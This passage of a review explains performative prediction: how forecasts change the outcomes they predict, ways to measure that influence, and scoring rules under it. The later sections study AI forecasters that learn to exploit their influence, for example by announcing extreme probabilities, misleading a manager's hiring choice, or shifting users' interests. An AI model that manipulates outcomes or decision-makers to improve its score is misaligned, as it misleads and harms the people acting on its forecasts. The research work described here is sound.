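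The choice of treatment sometimes affected the predictions more than the type of model did. Yet every combination of model and treatment performed almost equally well on defendants with known outcomes, scoring between 9.8 and 11.5 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A developer could therefore choose any of the five treatments and report similar accuracy, even though the choice could change a particular defendant's risk score.

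A COMPAS validation is most informative about release for defendants whom nearly every judge releases, because few of their outcomes are missing. For defendants whom every judge jails, the court has almost no record of what similar people do when released before trial, so a risk score for their release has to be extrapolated from other defendants.

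## Methods for recovering accuracy without the influence

The studies of house prices and bail relied on events outside the researchers' control, such as updates to Zillow's algorithm and the rotas that assigned judges. A company or hospital that makes its own predictions can take a more direct approach by hiding some of them at random and observing what happens.

### Hiding predictions at random

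In a random holdout, the organisation records a prediction for every case but neither shows nor uses the predictions for a randomly chosen group. Once the outcomes are known, it compares the average error in this hidden group with that in the remaining cases. The hidden group's error estimates the model's error without the predictions' influence, and the difference between the groups estimates how much showing or using the predictions changed the error. Random selection should make the hidden cases similar to the others, even in ways that nobody recorded.

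Suppose a property website wants to be able to detect a gap of two percentage points, such as a mean error of 8% for hidden homes and 6% for shown ones. If errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of sales it needs in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 2² = 392.

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. If the website hides only 5% of its estimates instead of half, it needs about 206 hidden sales and 3,900 shown ones. It must hide the estimates well before the homes are listed, because owners may use them to set a list price. If 5% of homes sell each year, getting 206 hidden sales means hiding the estimates of about 4,100 homes for a year.

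A smaller effect takes more sales to detect. If the pass-through is 0.15, showing the estimates would cut a mean error of 8% by at most 1.2 points, and the website would need 2.8 times as many sales.

The hidden group's error still includes noise in sale prices, so the gap between the two groups' errors doesn't directly give the pass-through. For example, suppose the valuations have a root-mean-square error of 8%, the noise is 5% and the pass-through is 50%. The hidden homes will have an error of 9.4% and the shown homes 6.4%, which is only 32% lower.

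Homes that don't sell can also distort the comparison, because owners who see an inflated estimate are more likely to withdraw their homes from sale. The website should therefore check whether the same share of homes sold in each group.

### When hidden homes have visible neighbours

Hiding one home's estimate doesn't remove the influence of its neighbours' estimates. Suppose every home in a neighbourhood would sell for $400,000 if no estimates were shown, and a model values each at $440,000. Homes with a displayed estimate sell for $420,000. The buyer and seller of a hidden home look at those sales and settle on $410,000. The measured error in the holdout is then $20,000 for shown homes and $30,000 for hidden ones, so the estimates appear to have moved prices by $10,000. They actually moved the shown homes' prices by $20,000, and the model's error would have been $40,000 if no estimates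 had been shown.

One remedy is to hide the estimates for all homes in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. This requires many more sales, because estimates for homes in the same neighbourhood tend to have similar errors. With 50 sales in each neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the sample has to be 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large. Each group then needs about 2,300 sales from 47 neighbourhoods.

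The website could also hide 10% of estimates in some neighbourhoods and 90% in others. If homes with hidden estimates sell closer to those estimates where most of their neighbours' estimates are visible, the difference measures the spillover. None of these designs removes the influence of rival websites, or the effect of past estimates on the prices the model learned from.

A doctor who sees many patients' risk scores may learn which kinds of patients the model scores as high-risk and start treating similar patients differently, even when their scores are hidden. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, suggest assigning each doctor only patients whose scores are hidden or only patients whose scores are shown, where that is ethical. This works only if the doctors who see no scores are not still using what they learned from scores in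 an earlier period.

### The ethics and size of a medical holdout

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want the holdout mainly for retraining the score. They describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score retrained on treated patients might estimate the risk at 30%, and doctors who trusted it would treat the patient less intensively than a 50% risk justifies. The holdout avoids this problem because its data come from patients whose doctors never saw a score.

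Patients in a holdout group receive no score, so they miss a warning that might have helped them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a holdout can still be the more ethical choice because it limits the harm to a small group. Without one, the score becomes less accurate for everyone as the population changes. A hospital can't replace the holdout with patients who received a score but no treatment, since the score may have influenced who went untreated. They accept that a holdout is wrong where it would be unacceptable for anyone to go without a score, and that it is easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay.

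This argument is weaker if the hospital only wants a better accuracy figure, because future patients gain less from the holdout. The hospital could avoid knowingly concealing a warning by storing patients' test results and calculating their scores after the outcomes are known. This removes only part of the objection, because the patients would still go without a warning.

To choose the size of the holdout, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise the total cost to all patients:

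total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the number of patients, n is the number in the holdout, and k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score. The average cost for a patient with a score, k₂(n), falls as the holdout grows because the model learns from more data. A larger holdout therefore gives most patients a better score but leaves more patients without one.

Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout has 10,271 women, or about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the model improves with data, gives 13,313. Both sizes give almost the same expected number of cases (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little.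 The researchers didn't have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the model would improve.

We can estimate the harm to the women in the holdout from the paper's figures. The rate of pre-eclampsia without the score is given as 2.35% in one place and 2.2% in another, compared with about 2.04% for women with a score. Among the 10,271 women in the holdout, that difference would mean 16 to 32 extra cases. The holdout would contain about 230 cases in all, enough to estimate to within six or seven percentage points the share that the score would have flagged.

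### Changing the displayed value at random

A website that doesn't want to hide its estimates can change them slightly instead. Suppose it raises a random half of them by 2% and lowers the rest by 2%. If homes with raised estimates sell for 0.6% more than the others, the pass-through is 0.6 ÷ 4, or 0.15. If they sell for 2.4% more, it is 0.6. The Zestimate studies leave the pass-through uncertain between these two values. To measure it to within 0.1, the website would need about 4,800 sales in each group, assuming that sale prices vary around the original estimates with a standard deviation of 10%.

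Noise doesn't bias this result, because a lottery decided which estimates to raise. But the result applies only to small changes, since owners may ignore large mistakes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang explain in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that we can use random changes to learn what would happen under a new model only if the old model had some chance of displaying each of the new model's predictions. With changes of up to 2%, we can therefore learn about new models whose estimates stay within 2% of the old model's.

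The website would also knowingly publish slightly wrong numbers. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that this can harm users and make the service less valuable. For credit scores, it would mean setting interest rates partly at random, which they say lending regulations prevent. The South African lender described earlier did randomise its rates, but only by offering discounts. Some organisations already add random noise to published predictions to protect people's privacy, and they could measure influence with little extra work by recording the noise.

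### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Many organisations turn a score into a label or an action at a fixed cutoff. People just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly identical, so a sudden jump in outcomes there is probably an effect of the label or action. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used it to study the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system predicts each student's chance of graduating on time and adds an error margin, usually three percentage points either way. It labels a student high risk if the whole range is below 78.5%, low risk if the whole range is above 78.5%, and moderate risk otherwise. For most students, the cutoffs are therefore predicted chances of about 75.5% and 81.5%.

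The researchers used only students within one percentage point of a cutoff. They fitted a straight line to graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

| Change of label | Students near the cutoff | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

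Both estimates suggest that the warnings were slightly self-defeating, as the state intended, but neither rules out zero effect. The full data covered about 215,000 students, but very few were close to a cutoff. A study would need roughly four times as many students close to a cutoff to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 4.8 points.

The design measures the effect of the label on students near the cutoff. It misses any effect of the score itself, which schools also see, because the score doesn't jump at the cutoff. The estimate could also be too high. If counsellors have limited time and spend it on high-risk students, some of the gap may come from moderate-risk students getting less help. The records can't show whether this happened because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on what schools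 did in response to the scores.

The system's scores ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, but were far too pessimistic. White students given about a 35% chance of graduating did so about 80% of the time. Successful help for at-risk students would produce this kind of gap, but the labels' estimated effects are much smaller than 45 points. Unless help worked far better for students well below the cutoff, most of the gap must come from errors in the model.

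Perdomo and colleagues also cite a trial that avoided the problem of too few students near a cutoff by randomly choosing which of 73 schools would use an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the system had no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades.

### Learning from past predictions

An organisation that has never run an experiment usually can't determine the influence from its old records. Suppose a model values homes at $4,000 per square metre, and they sell for that price. Buyers may be ignoring the estimate, or they may be paying $2,000 per square metre plus half of the estimate. Both explanations fit every sale. But if a new model values homes at $5,000 per square metre, prices will stay at $4,000 under the first explanation and rise to $4,500 under the second.

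Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang prove that this problem generally arises when a model always gives the same prediction for the same inputs. They identify three exceptions, all of which require the organisation to have recorded its predictions. Two of these are random variation in the predictions and predictions that take only a few values, such as risk labels. With a label, researchers can compare people just above and just below the cutoff. If the label adds the same amount to everyone's outcome, the result also applies to people far from the cutoff.

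The remaining exception is a model that is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. Suppose buyers' own valuations rise in a straight line with floor area, but the model's estimates include an extra $10 times the square of the area. If sale prices include an extra $2 times the square of the area, that curve can only have come from the estimates, so the pass-through is 0.2. This depends on the assumption that buyers' own valuations have no curve, but a model trained on house prices has probably learned a curve because prices were already curved. The method works only for patterns known to have come from the model.

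The three researchers tested their results on census income data with simulated influence. When one of the exceptions applied, a second model that used the recorded predictions as an input could predict outcomes under a new model. When none applied, including the recorded predictions made the second model less accurate. These tests show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice.

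Ignoring influence adds error, which we can calculate in a simple case. Suppose a company trains a new model on outcomes collected under an old one, then switches to the new model. If the pass-through α is constant and the new model fitted the old data as well as possible, its mean squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the old and new predictions. With a pass-through of 0.5 and predictions that typically differ by $30,000, the increase equals the mean squared error from being off by $15,000 on every home. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang therefore recommend changing models gradually when the only evidence is past records.

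### Measuring a platform's influence from outside

Outsiders can sometimes run the experiment themselves. One proposed measure, performative power, is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform could cause by switching to another of its available options. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt measured it for online search. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged some search results before users saw them. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

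The first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. These figures are lower bounds on Google's performative power, because a search engine could make much larger changes.

The experiment also shows why clicks are a poor test of a ranking. Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average, so all of these rankings would have passed a test that checked only whether the top result was the most clicked. Google's order did contain information, since its first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there. The researchers needed the random swaps to separate that information from the effect of position.

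The method assumes that rearranging one search doesn't change how people respond to the next. This assumption would fail if users noticed worse results and lost trust in the search engine, so the researchers made only small changes. A similar experiment on Bing, part of a European Commission investigation, ended after a week because the results had deteriorated too much. The researchers also recruited the volunteers personally, although the Commission had found an effect of similar size in Britain for a drop of two places.

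Performative power can show whether the measured error needs correcting, though it doesn't give the baseline error. If a platform can barely move outcomes, its measured error is close to its baseline error.

### Detecting drift that a model caused

Companies often run software that alerts them to changes in their data, known as drift. Most of this software can't distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes. Fybish and Susnjak explain that a hospital's patients may change because the population is ageing or because the hospital's own triage system has altered who arrives.

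*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for drift caused by predictions. The test divides cases into bands by one feature, such as income, and gives everyone in a band the same prediction, regardless of what the model would predict. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions between bands. If approving loans for one income band attracts more applicants from that band, their numbers should rise while the approvals last and stop rising after the swap. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow the same schedule.

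Gower-Winter and colleagues had no real data with known influence, so they added simulated influence to all their datasets. The test detected strong influence reliably and weak influence much less often. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no influence, which they consider low, although they had set the significance level at 1%. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent.

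The simulations also included a common type of alarm that responds when a model's error rises. It never detected the influence, because the self-fulfilling predictions in these simulations lowered the error. Another alarm, which monitored the features, often did better than the new test, but it couldn't identify the cause of a change.

The new test requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify for loans and indefensible for many medical decisions. It also has to run before the model and the population settle into a stable pattern, because after that no drift remains to detect. It detects only changes in which cases arrive, so it would miss a valuation that raises a home's price without changing which homes come up for sale.

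### Confidence intervals when errors carry over

Retraining on influenced data also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. In the earlier example, an agency's announcement q makes the chance of a bank run 0.1 + 0.8q. Suppose the agency observes 400 banks each year and announces the share that had runs. Near the stable forecast of 50%, chance alone gives that share a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But if last year's announcement was five points too high, this year's rate of runs will be four points higher. The new announcement therefore carries over 80% of the previous error, in addition to the new sampling error.

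After many years, the variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, times the variance from a single year's sample, so the real standard error is about 4.2 points. An agency that uses only the latest sample reports a 95% interval of about 4.9 points either way, but such intervals contain the stable forecast only about 76% of the time.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to calculate intervals that include the inherited error. The difficult part is estimating how strongly outcomes respond to the model. They do this by making small changes to the deployed model and observing the results. They tested the method on simulated data, on an educational intervention and on a system that chooses between language models and learns from the responses it selects. In all three, conventional intervals could exclude the stable model far too often, even though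 they were accurate for the best model for the latest data.

The method needs large samples in each round, and the predictions' influence must be weak enough for retraining to converge. Its intervals also describe the stable forecast, which is the wrong quantity for anyone who wants the baseline.

### Grading forecasts that state their conditions

Some predictions influence outcomes mainly through a decision that the forecaster can name. An epidemiologist might forecast 20,000 hospital admissions a week without new restrictions and 12,000 with them. If the government reads the first forecast, imposes restrictions and sees 12,500 admissions, an ordinary comparison would show a large error in the first forecast. A conditional comparison uses only the second forecast, because only its condition occurred.

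The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has collected forecasts of this kind from several teams since December 2020. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (2023), Howerton and colleagues found that its scenarios stayed close to events for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, the combined forecasts' ranges contained the outcome about as often as they were supposed to.

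No scenario matches events exactly, so someone has to decide which ones came close enough to grade. They should base that decision on the stated conditions, such as vaccination rates, without looking at the hospital admissions being forecast. Otherwise they may pick the scenario with the best forecast and make the forecasters look more accurate than they were.

Conditional grading also leaves gaps. If governments always act when forecasts are alarming, nobody can grade the forecasts of what would happen if they didn't, which is the selective labels problem again. Governments will mostly impose restrictions in the worst outbreaks, so the record of forecasts that assume restrictions may not carry over to milder outbreaks. People may also react in ways that the conditions don't cover. If a frightening forecast persuades them to stay at home before any restrictions begin, it has still changed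 the outcome it will be graded against.

### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on what the organisation can change and which records it has kept.

| Situation | Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions can be hidden, and cases barely affect one another | Hide randomly chosen cases | Baseline error, including noise | Some people miss a useful prediction |
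| Neighbours or staff spread the influence | Hide predictions for whole neighbourhoods, wards or schools | Baseline error with less spillover | Needs a much larger sample |
| Every case needs a prediction, but its value can vary slightly | Change the displayed value at random | Pass-through for small changes | May not apply to large errors |
| A score triggers a label or action at a cutoff | Compare cases just above and below it | Effect of the label near the cutoff | Few cases are close enough |
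| Only past records exist, including the predictions people saw | Look for patterns that only the model could have caused | Pass-through | Depends on assumptions about how people would behave without the model |
| An outsider can alter what users see | Run a browser experiment | Lower bound on the platform's influence | Doesn't give the baseline error |
| A model may be changing which cases arrive | Alternate predictions between groups | Whether the model is causing drift | Requires deliberately wrong predictions |
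| A company repeatedly retrains its model | Include inherited error in confidence intervals | Uncertainty about the stable model | The stable model may be far from the baseline |
| Influence works mainly through a known decision | Grade conditional forecasts | Accuracy under conditions that occurred | Other conditions remain untested |

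## Scoring rules when the forecaster can move the outcome

When an employer pays a forecaster for low error, or developers train a model to reduce it, influence over the outcome changes which forecast is best to give, as well as distorting the measured error. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but the agency that forecasts bank runs can improve its Brier score by announcing a figure it doesn't believe.

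### The Brier score of a bank-run forecast

Announcing a probability q makes the chance of a run f = 0.1 + 0.8q. If a run follows, the Brier score is (1 − q)², and if not, it is q². The expected score is therefore

f(1 − q)² + (1 − f)q² = f − 2fq + q².

Replacing f with 0.1 + 0.8q gives

0.1 + 0.8q − 2q(0.1 + 0.8q) + q² = 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q².

Lower scores are better. Announcing the calibrated forecast of 50% gives an expected score of 0.1 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.25, the worst the agency can get. Announcing 0% or 100% gives an expected score of 0.1.

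To see why, write the expected score as

f − 2fq + q² = (q − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the squared gap between the announcement and the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when f is 50%. A rain forecaster can change only the first term, but the agency can change both. If it announces zero, the true chance becomes 10%, which adds 0.01 to the first term but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.09. Announcing 100% gives the same score, although it leads to runs at 90 banks out of 100 instead of 10.

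Weaker influence leads to milder exaggeration. The table shows the announcement with the best expected Brier score when the calibrated forecast would be 70%.

| Pass-through α | Best-scoring announcement | True probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.25% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 94% |

Unless the best announcement is 0% or 100%, it differs from the true probability by α times its distance from 50%. In the first row, where forecasts are self-defeating, the forecaster scores better by understating the risk, because a lower forecast makes the event more likely and so easier to predict.

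### Why a different scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper rule has this problem. (A rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting honestly.) They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public, which makes it a fixed point.

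The problem comes from the same feature that makes a rule proper. Suppose higher scores are better, and let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who announces q when the true probability is q. For any fixed announcement, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability. Under a proper rule, an honest announcement has at least as high an expected score as any other, so G is the maximum of all these lines and must curve upwards. Some extreme honest forecasts therefore have a higher expected score than more moderate ones.

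If the true probability always matched the forecast, a forecaster would choose whichever probability has the highest G. Adding a very slight pull towards 70% leaves 70% as the only calibrated forecast, but it barely changes the scores of the other forecasts, so one of them still beats 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth curves, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except possibly at 0% or 100%.

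How far the forecaster strays does depend on the rule. With two outcomes, the best announcement misses the true probability by

α × G′(q)/G″(q),

where G′ is the slope of G and G″ its curvature. At a pass-through of 0.25, the worst possible error is 12.5 percentage points with the Brier score and about 5.6 with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The logarithmic score can still allow large relative errors for rare events. If the calibrated forecast is 4.5%, the forecaster does best by announcing about 2%, and the true chance is then almost 4%.

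Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, a suitable rule can make the error as small as we like, provided we know an upper limit on the forecast's influence on the outcome. Their proof uses rules in which G′ grows exponentially, so that the curvature is always much larger than the slope. To keep errors within one percentage point at a pass-through of 0.8, such a rule must penalize a small misreport about 600,000 times as heavily near 67% as near 50%. No employer would pay a forecaster on those terms, and a model trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near 50%. Every rule that achieves such small errors has some version of this imbalance in penalties.

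The rule also favours some calibrated forecasts over others. For the bank with the S-shaped response, where 10%, 50% and 90% are all calibrated, an exponential rule that gives higher scores to higher probabilities would favour 90%, and its mirror image would favour 10%. The rule's designer therefore has to know which outcome is better.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. For example, if an agency forecasts growth, stagnation or recession, an exponential rule based on the probability of recession gives it no reason to divide the remaining probability correctly between growth and stagnation. They also prove that when the forecast has a weak influence on the outcome, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to that influence.

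They also simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the Brier score, with 948 randomly generated straight-line responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was a distance of 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point. Overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven would give a distance of 0.1. These are large errors for a forecaster who knows exactly how people will react. But the responses were random, so we can't infer from these averages how large the errors would be for real forecasts.

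### Which training methods reward influence

To exploit its influence on the outcome, a forecaster has to take that influence into account, which many training methods don't do. Suppose a model announces a 20% risk of a run, which makes the true risk 26%. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model in the direction that would have reduced its error, treats the observed outcomes as fixed. Since runs are more common than the model predicted, it raises the forecast, which reaches 50% after many rounds. A method that also counts the forecast's effect on the outcome would lower the forecast instead, because the expected score 0.1 + 0.6q − 0.6q² improves as q falls from 20% to zero. Treutlein and Hudson analyse the difference between these two calculations in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*.

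A model trained only on past questions can't change the answers, so its training doesn't reward influence. Reinforcement learning could reward it if developers let the model publish different forecasts and reinforced those that later scored best. Choosing between models could also reward influence. Suppose a company tries three models in separate regions with identical banks, and they always announce 0%, 50% and 90% respectively. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15. The company keeps the first model, although nobody designed it to influence depositors. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *predictors as agents* makes a similar point about testing many random parameter settings and keeping the best.

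*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a simple prediction problem. A model had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for both. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero next time, which made it easier to predict. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. Models trained in large populations often did, under population-based training, which runs many copies of a model and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best.

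Q-learning, a standard training method, can also cause this behavior without selection among copies. In another test, Krueger and colleagues gave an agent the option of taking a larger reward now at the expense of its next one. They set it to maximize only its immediate reward, yet in three of five runs it gave up the larger reward 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its previous choice, it credited the current choice with benefits that came from the previous one.

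In a simulated news service, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of what users would click, but it also changed users' interests more and caused more of them to leave. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each model between copies of its environment, so that any influence the model had would benefit a different model. This worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

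*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists further ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence. The model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, either because developers built it that way or because it learned to. A model trained only on historical data might also have learned to pursue a good score in general, and then influence outcomes to get one once it is in use. This last possibility is harder to rule out by inspecting the training data, which would contain no examples of the behaviour.

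### The Predict-O-Matic and some real cases

*The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* is a short story about a forecasting machine built to be as accurate as possible. People act on its forecasts about shares and elections, which makes those forecasts come true. The narrator worries that the machine will push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, however unpleasant. The story only illustrates this incentive.

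*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects actual cases, some of which its author labels as speculative:

- In 2014, a forecast projected that Ebola cases might reach 1.4 million by early 2015 without further intervention. The forecast was far too high, but it helped prompt the international response that contained the epidemic.
- Confident forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 American election may have reduced turnout among Clinton's supporters. FBI director James Comey later acknowledged that expecting Clinton to win was a factor in the decision to tell Congress about a reopened investigation.
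- In 2017, an unknown pollster published a poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead in a Michigan Senate race. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the sitting senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist believed that users of the site had invented the poll, partly to profit from the movement.

None of these cases shows a forecaster changing events to improve an accuracy score. The Ebola forecast scored terribly but probably did good. The fake poll moved a market price, but as far as anyone knows it did not affect the election.

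The fake poll also shows that markets can reward traders for causing surprising outcomes instead of predictable ones. A trader profits by being more accurate than the current price, so someone who can make an unlikely event happen can bet on it cheaply and then cause it.

### Training towards a calibrated forecast

One remedy is to use only methods that adjust the forecast as if it had no effect on the outcome. If these methods settle on a forecast, it will be calibrated. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets also come close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price.

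This removes the reward for extreme announcements but doesn't protect the banks, because the agency would go back to announcing 50%, which causes extra runs. When several forecasts are calibrated, Oesterheld and colleagues think it is safer for the model's forecast to depend on where training starts than for the model to pick the one with the best score, because then nothing in the process is optimizing for a particular outcome. Training could still produce a harmful forecast by accident. The remedy also fails if the company later chooses between several such models by their scores in use, since that restores the incentive.

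### Scoring forecasters against each other

Another remedy is to give each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others, so that the total is always zero. With two forecasters who announce q₁ and q₂, the difference between their expected Brier scores is

(q₁ − f)² − (q₂ − f)².

The unpredictability term f(1 − f) cancels because it is the same for both forecasters, so neither one benefits any longer from making the outcome easier to predict.

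Suppose the agency publishes the average of the two forecasts, so that f = 0.1 + 0.4(q₁ + q₂). The difference becomes

0.2(q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 1).

For any q₂, the first forecaster minimizes this by announcing 50%, and the second forecaster also does best by announcing 50%. Competition therefore restores calibration in this example, even though both forecasters know they can influence depositors. But it leads to the same 50% forecast, and so to the same 50 runs.

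Hudson instead uses the method to help someone choose between actions. Forecasters predict what will happen under each action, and the decision-maker then picks one. Stating the action removes much of the forecast's influence on the outcome, but a forecaster can still influence the choice. Suppose a manager can hire developer A, who has a 50% chance of finishing a project on time, or developer B, who has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A hired and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. By claiming that A has only a 20% chance, the forecaster gets B hired and improves the expected score to 0.19, and nobody will discover the lie because A never does the work.

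Hudson proves that two or more forecasters with the same information have no reason to do this if the manager scores them against each other and judges each developer by the most favourable forecast. In every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own forecasts), the manager hires the better developer and the forecasts for that developer are honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so the right incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

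In Hudson's experiments, models predicted the results of eight possible actions in a small artificial environment. Ordinary training that accounted for the predictions' influence made the models more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decisions stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy and decisions both kept improving, and the training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned.

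The proof assumes that the forecasters have equal information, and the method can fail when they don't. Suppose A has a 70% chance of finishing on time and B has 75%. The first forecaster knows B's chance but wrongly believes that A's is 60%, while the second knows both. If both are honest, the manager hires B and the forecasters tie. If the second instead claims 76% for A, the manager hires A. The second forecaster is then off by six points and the first by ten, so the second wins by misleading the manager. The method still worked in Hudson's experiments, which included models that disagreed somewhat.

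### Decision markets with some random decisions

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues solve the problem of unequal information by making some decisions at random. In a decision market, experts take turns updating a public forecast for each possible action, and each is paid according to how much their update improves the score. Suppose a manager is choosing between two job candidates, and the market gives A a 60% chance of success and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, having left B's forecast unchanged. By pretending that B's chance is below 70%, the expert gets A hired and earns a reward for correcting A's forecast.

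Now suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast with 90% probability and the other developer with 10% probability. The market divides each score by the probability of the decision that the manager made. If A has the worse forecast but is hired anyway, the expert's reward for correcting A's figure is multiplied by ten, which exactly offsets the 10% chance of A being hired. The expected reward is the same whichever developer the manager favours, so the expert has no reason to lie. Researchers use the same weighting to correct for released defendants being an unusual group.

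Chen and colleagues prove that such a market gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. In the example, random hiring lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 79%. A manager who randomised only 1% of the time would lower it by a tenth of a percentage point, but would have to multiply some scores by 100. As the probability of randomising approaches zero, the sponsor's maximum possible loss grows without limit.

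This makes decision markets suitable for choices between acceptable options, such as two website designs, but not for choices where one option could be catastrophic, because nobody should agree to take that option even occasionally. The guarantee also assumes that experts consider one update at a time. An expert who plans to trade again may mislead the others first and correct them later at a profit.

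Some designs avoid random decisions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has people report on borrowers at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. They can't be sure who will get a loan, and under certain conditions this uncertainty serves the same purpose as a random decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead scores experts against an observable proxy for the consequences of each action, so the quality of the incentives depends on how well the proxy represents those consequences.

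### Forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes training a forecaster by rewarding it only when nobody sees its answer. The forecaster, called a "counterfactual oracle", is an AI system that answers questions about the future. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle receives no reward. The oracle therefore can't increase its reward by influencing the outcome, and it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer.

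Armstrong and O'Rourke tested an oracle on 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was made public, the company's profit became 70% of its baseline (the profit it would otherwise have made) plus 60% of the predicted figure. With a baseline of 6, a public prediction of 6 would raise the profit to 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. A public prediction would have had to be 10.5 to be accurate, so the oracle's answer would have been much too low for a reader who wanted to know the actual profit.

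Whether that is a fault depends on what the reader needs. For the bank, the oracle's forecast of a run would be 10%, and publishing it would raise the chance to 18%. A regulator who wants to know how sound the bank was before anyone published a forecast needs the 10% figure, but one who has to prepare for the coming year needs the 18%.

The method also works only for questions that a computer can score without anyone reading the answer. To score a prediction about whether a treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment even when the answer is hidden. They also can't respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then score best by predicting what happens after people read the second one's answer, so an oracle's answer would again influence the outcome. If only 1% of answers are hidden, the oracle learns from only ten outcomes per thousand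 questions.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which answers are hidden only inside the model that the system uses to plan them. People can then read every answer, but the forecast depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer, and there are no real cases of hidden answers to check the forecast against.

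## Evaluating AI forecasters that people act on

In most tests of AI forecasters, hardly anyone acts on the forecasts before the outcome is known, so the forecasts resemble the hidden answers of a counterfactual oracle. On these tests, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people.

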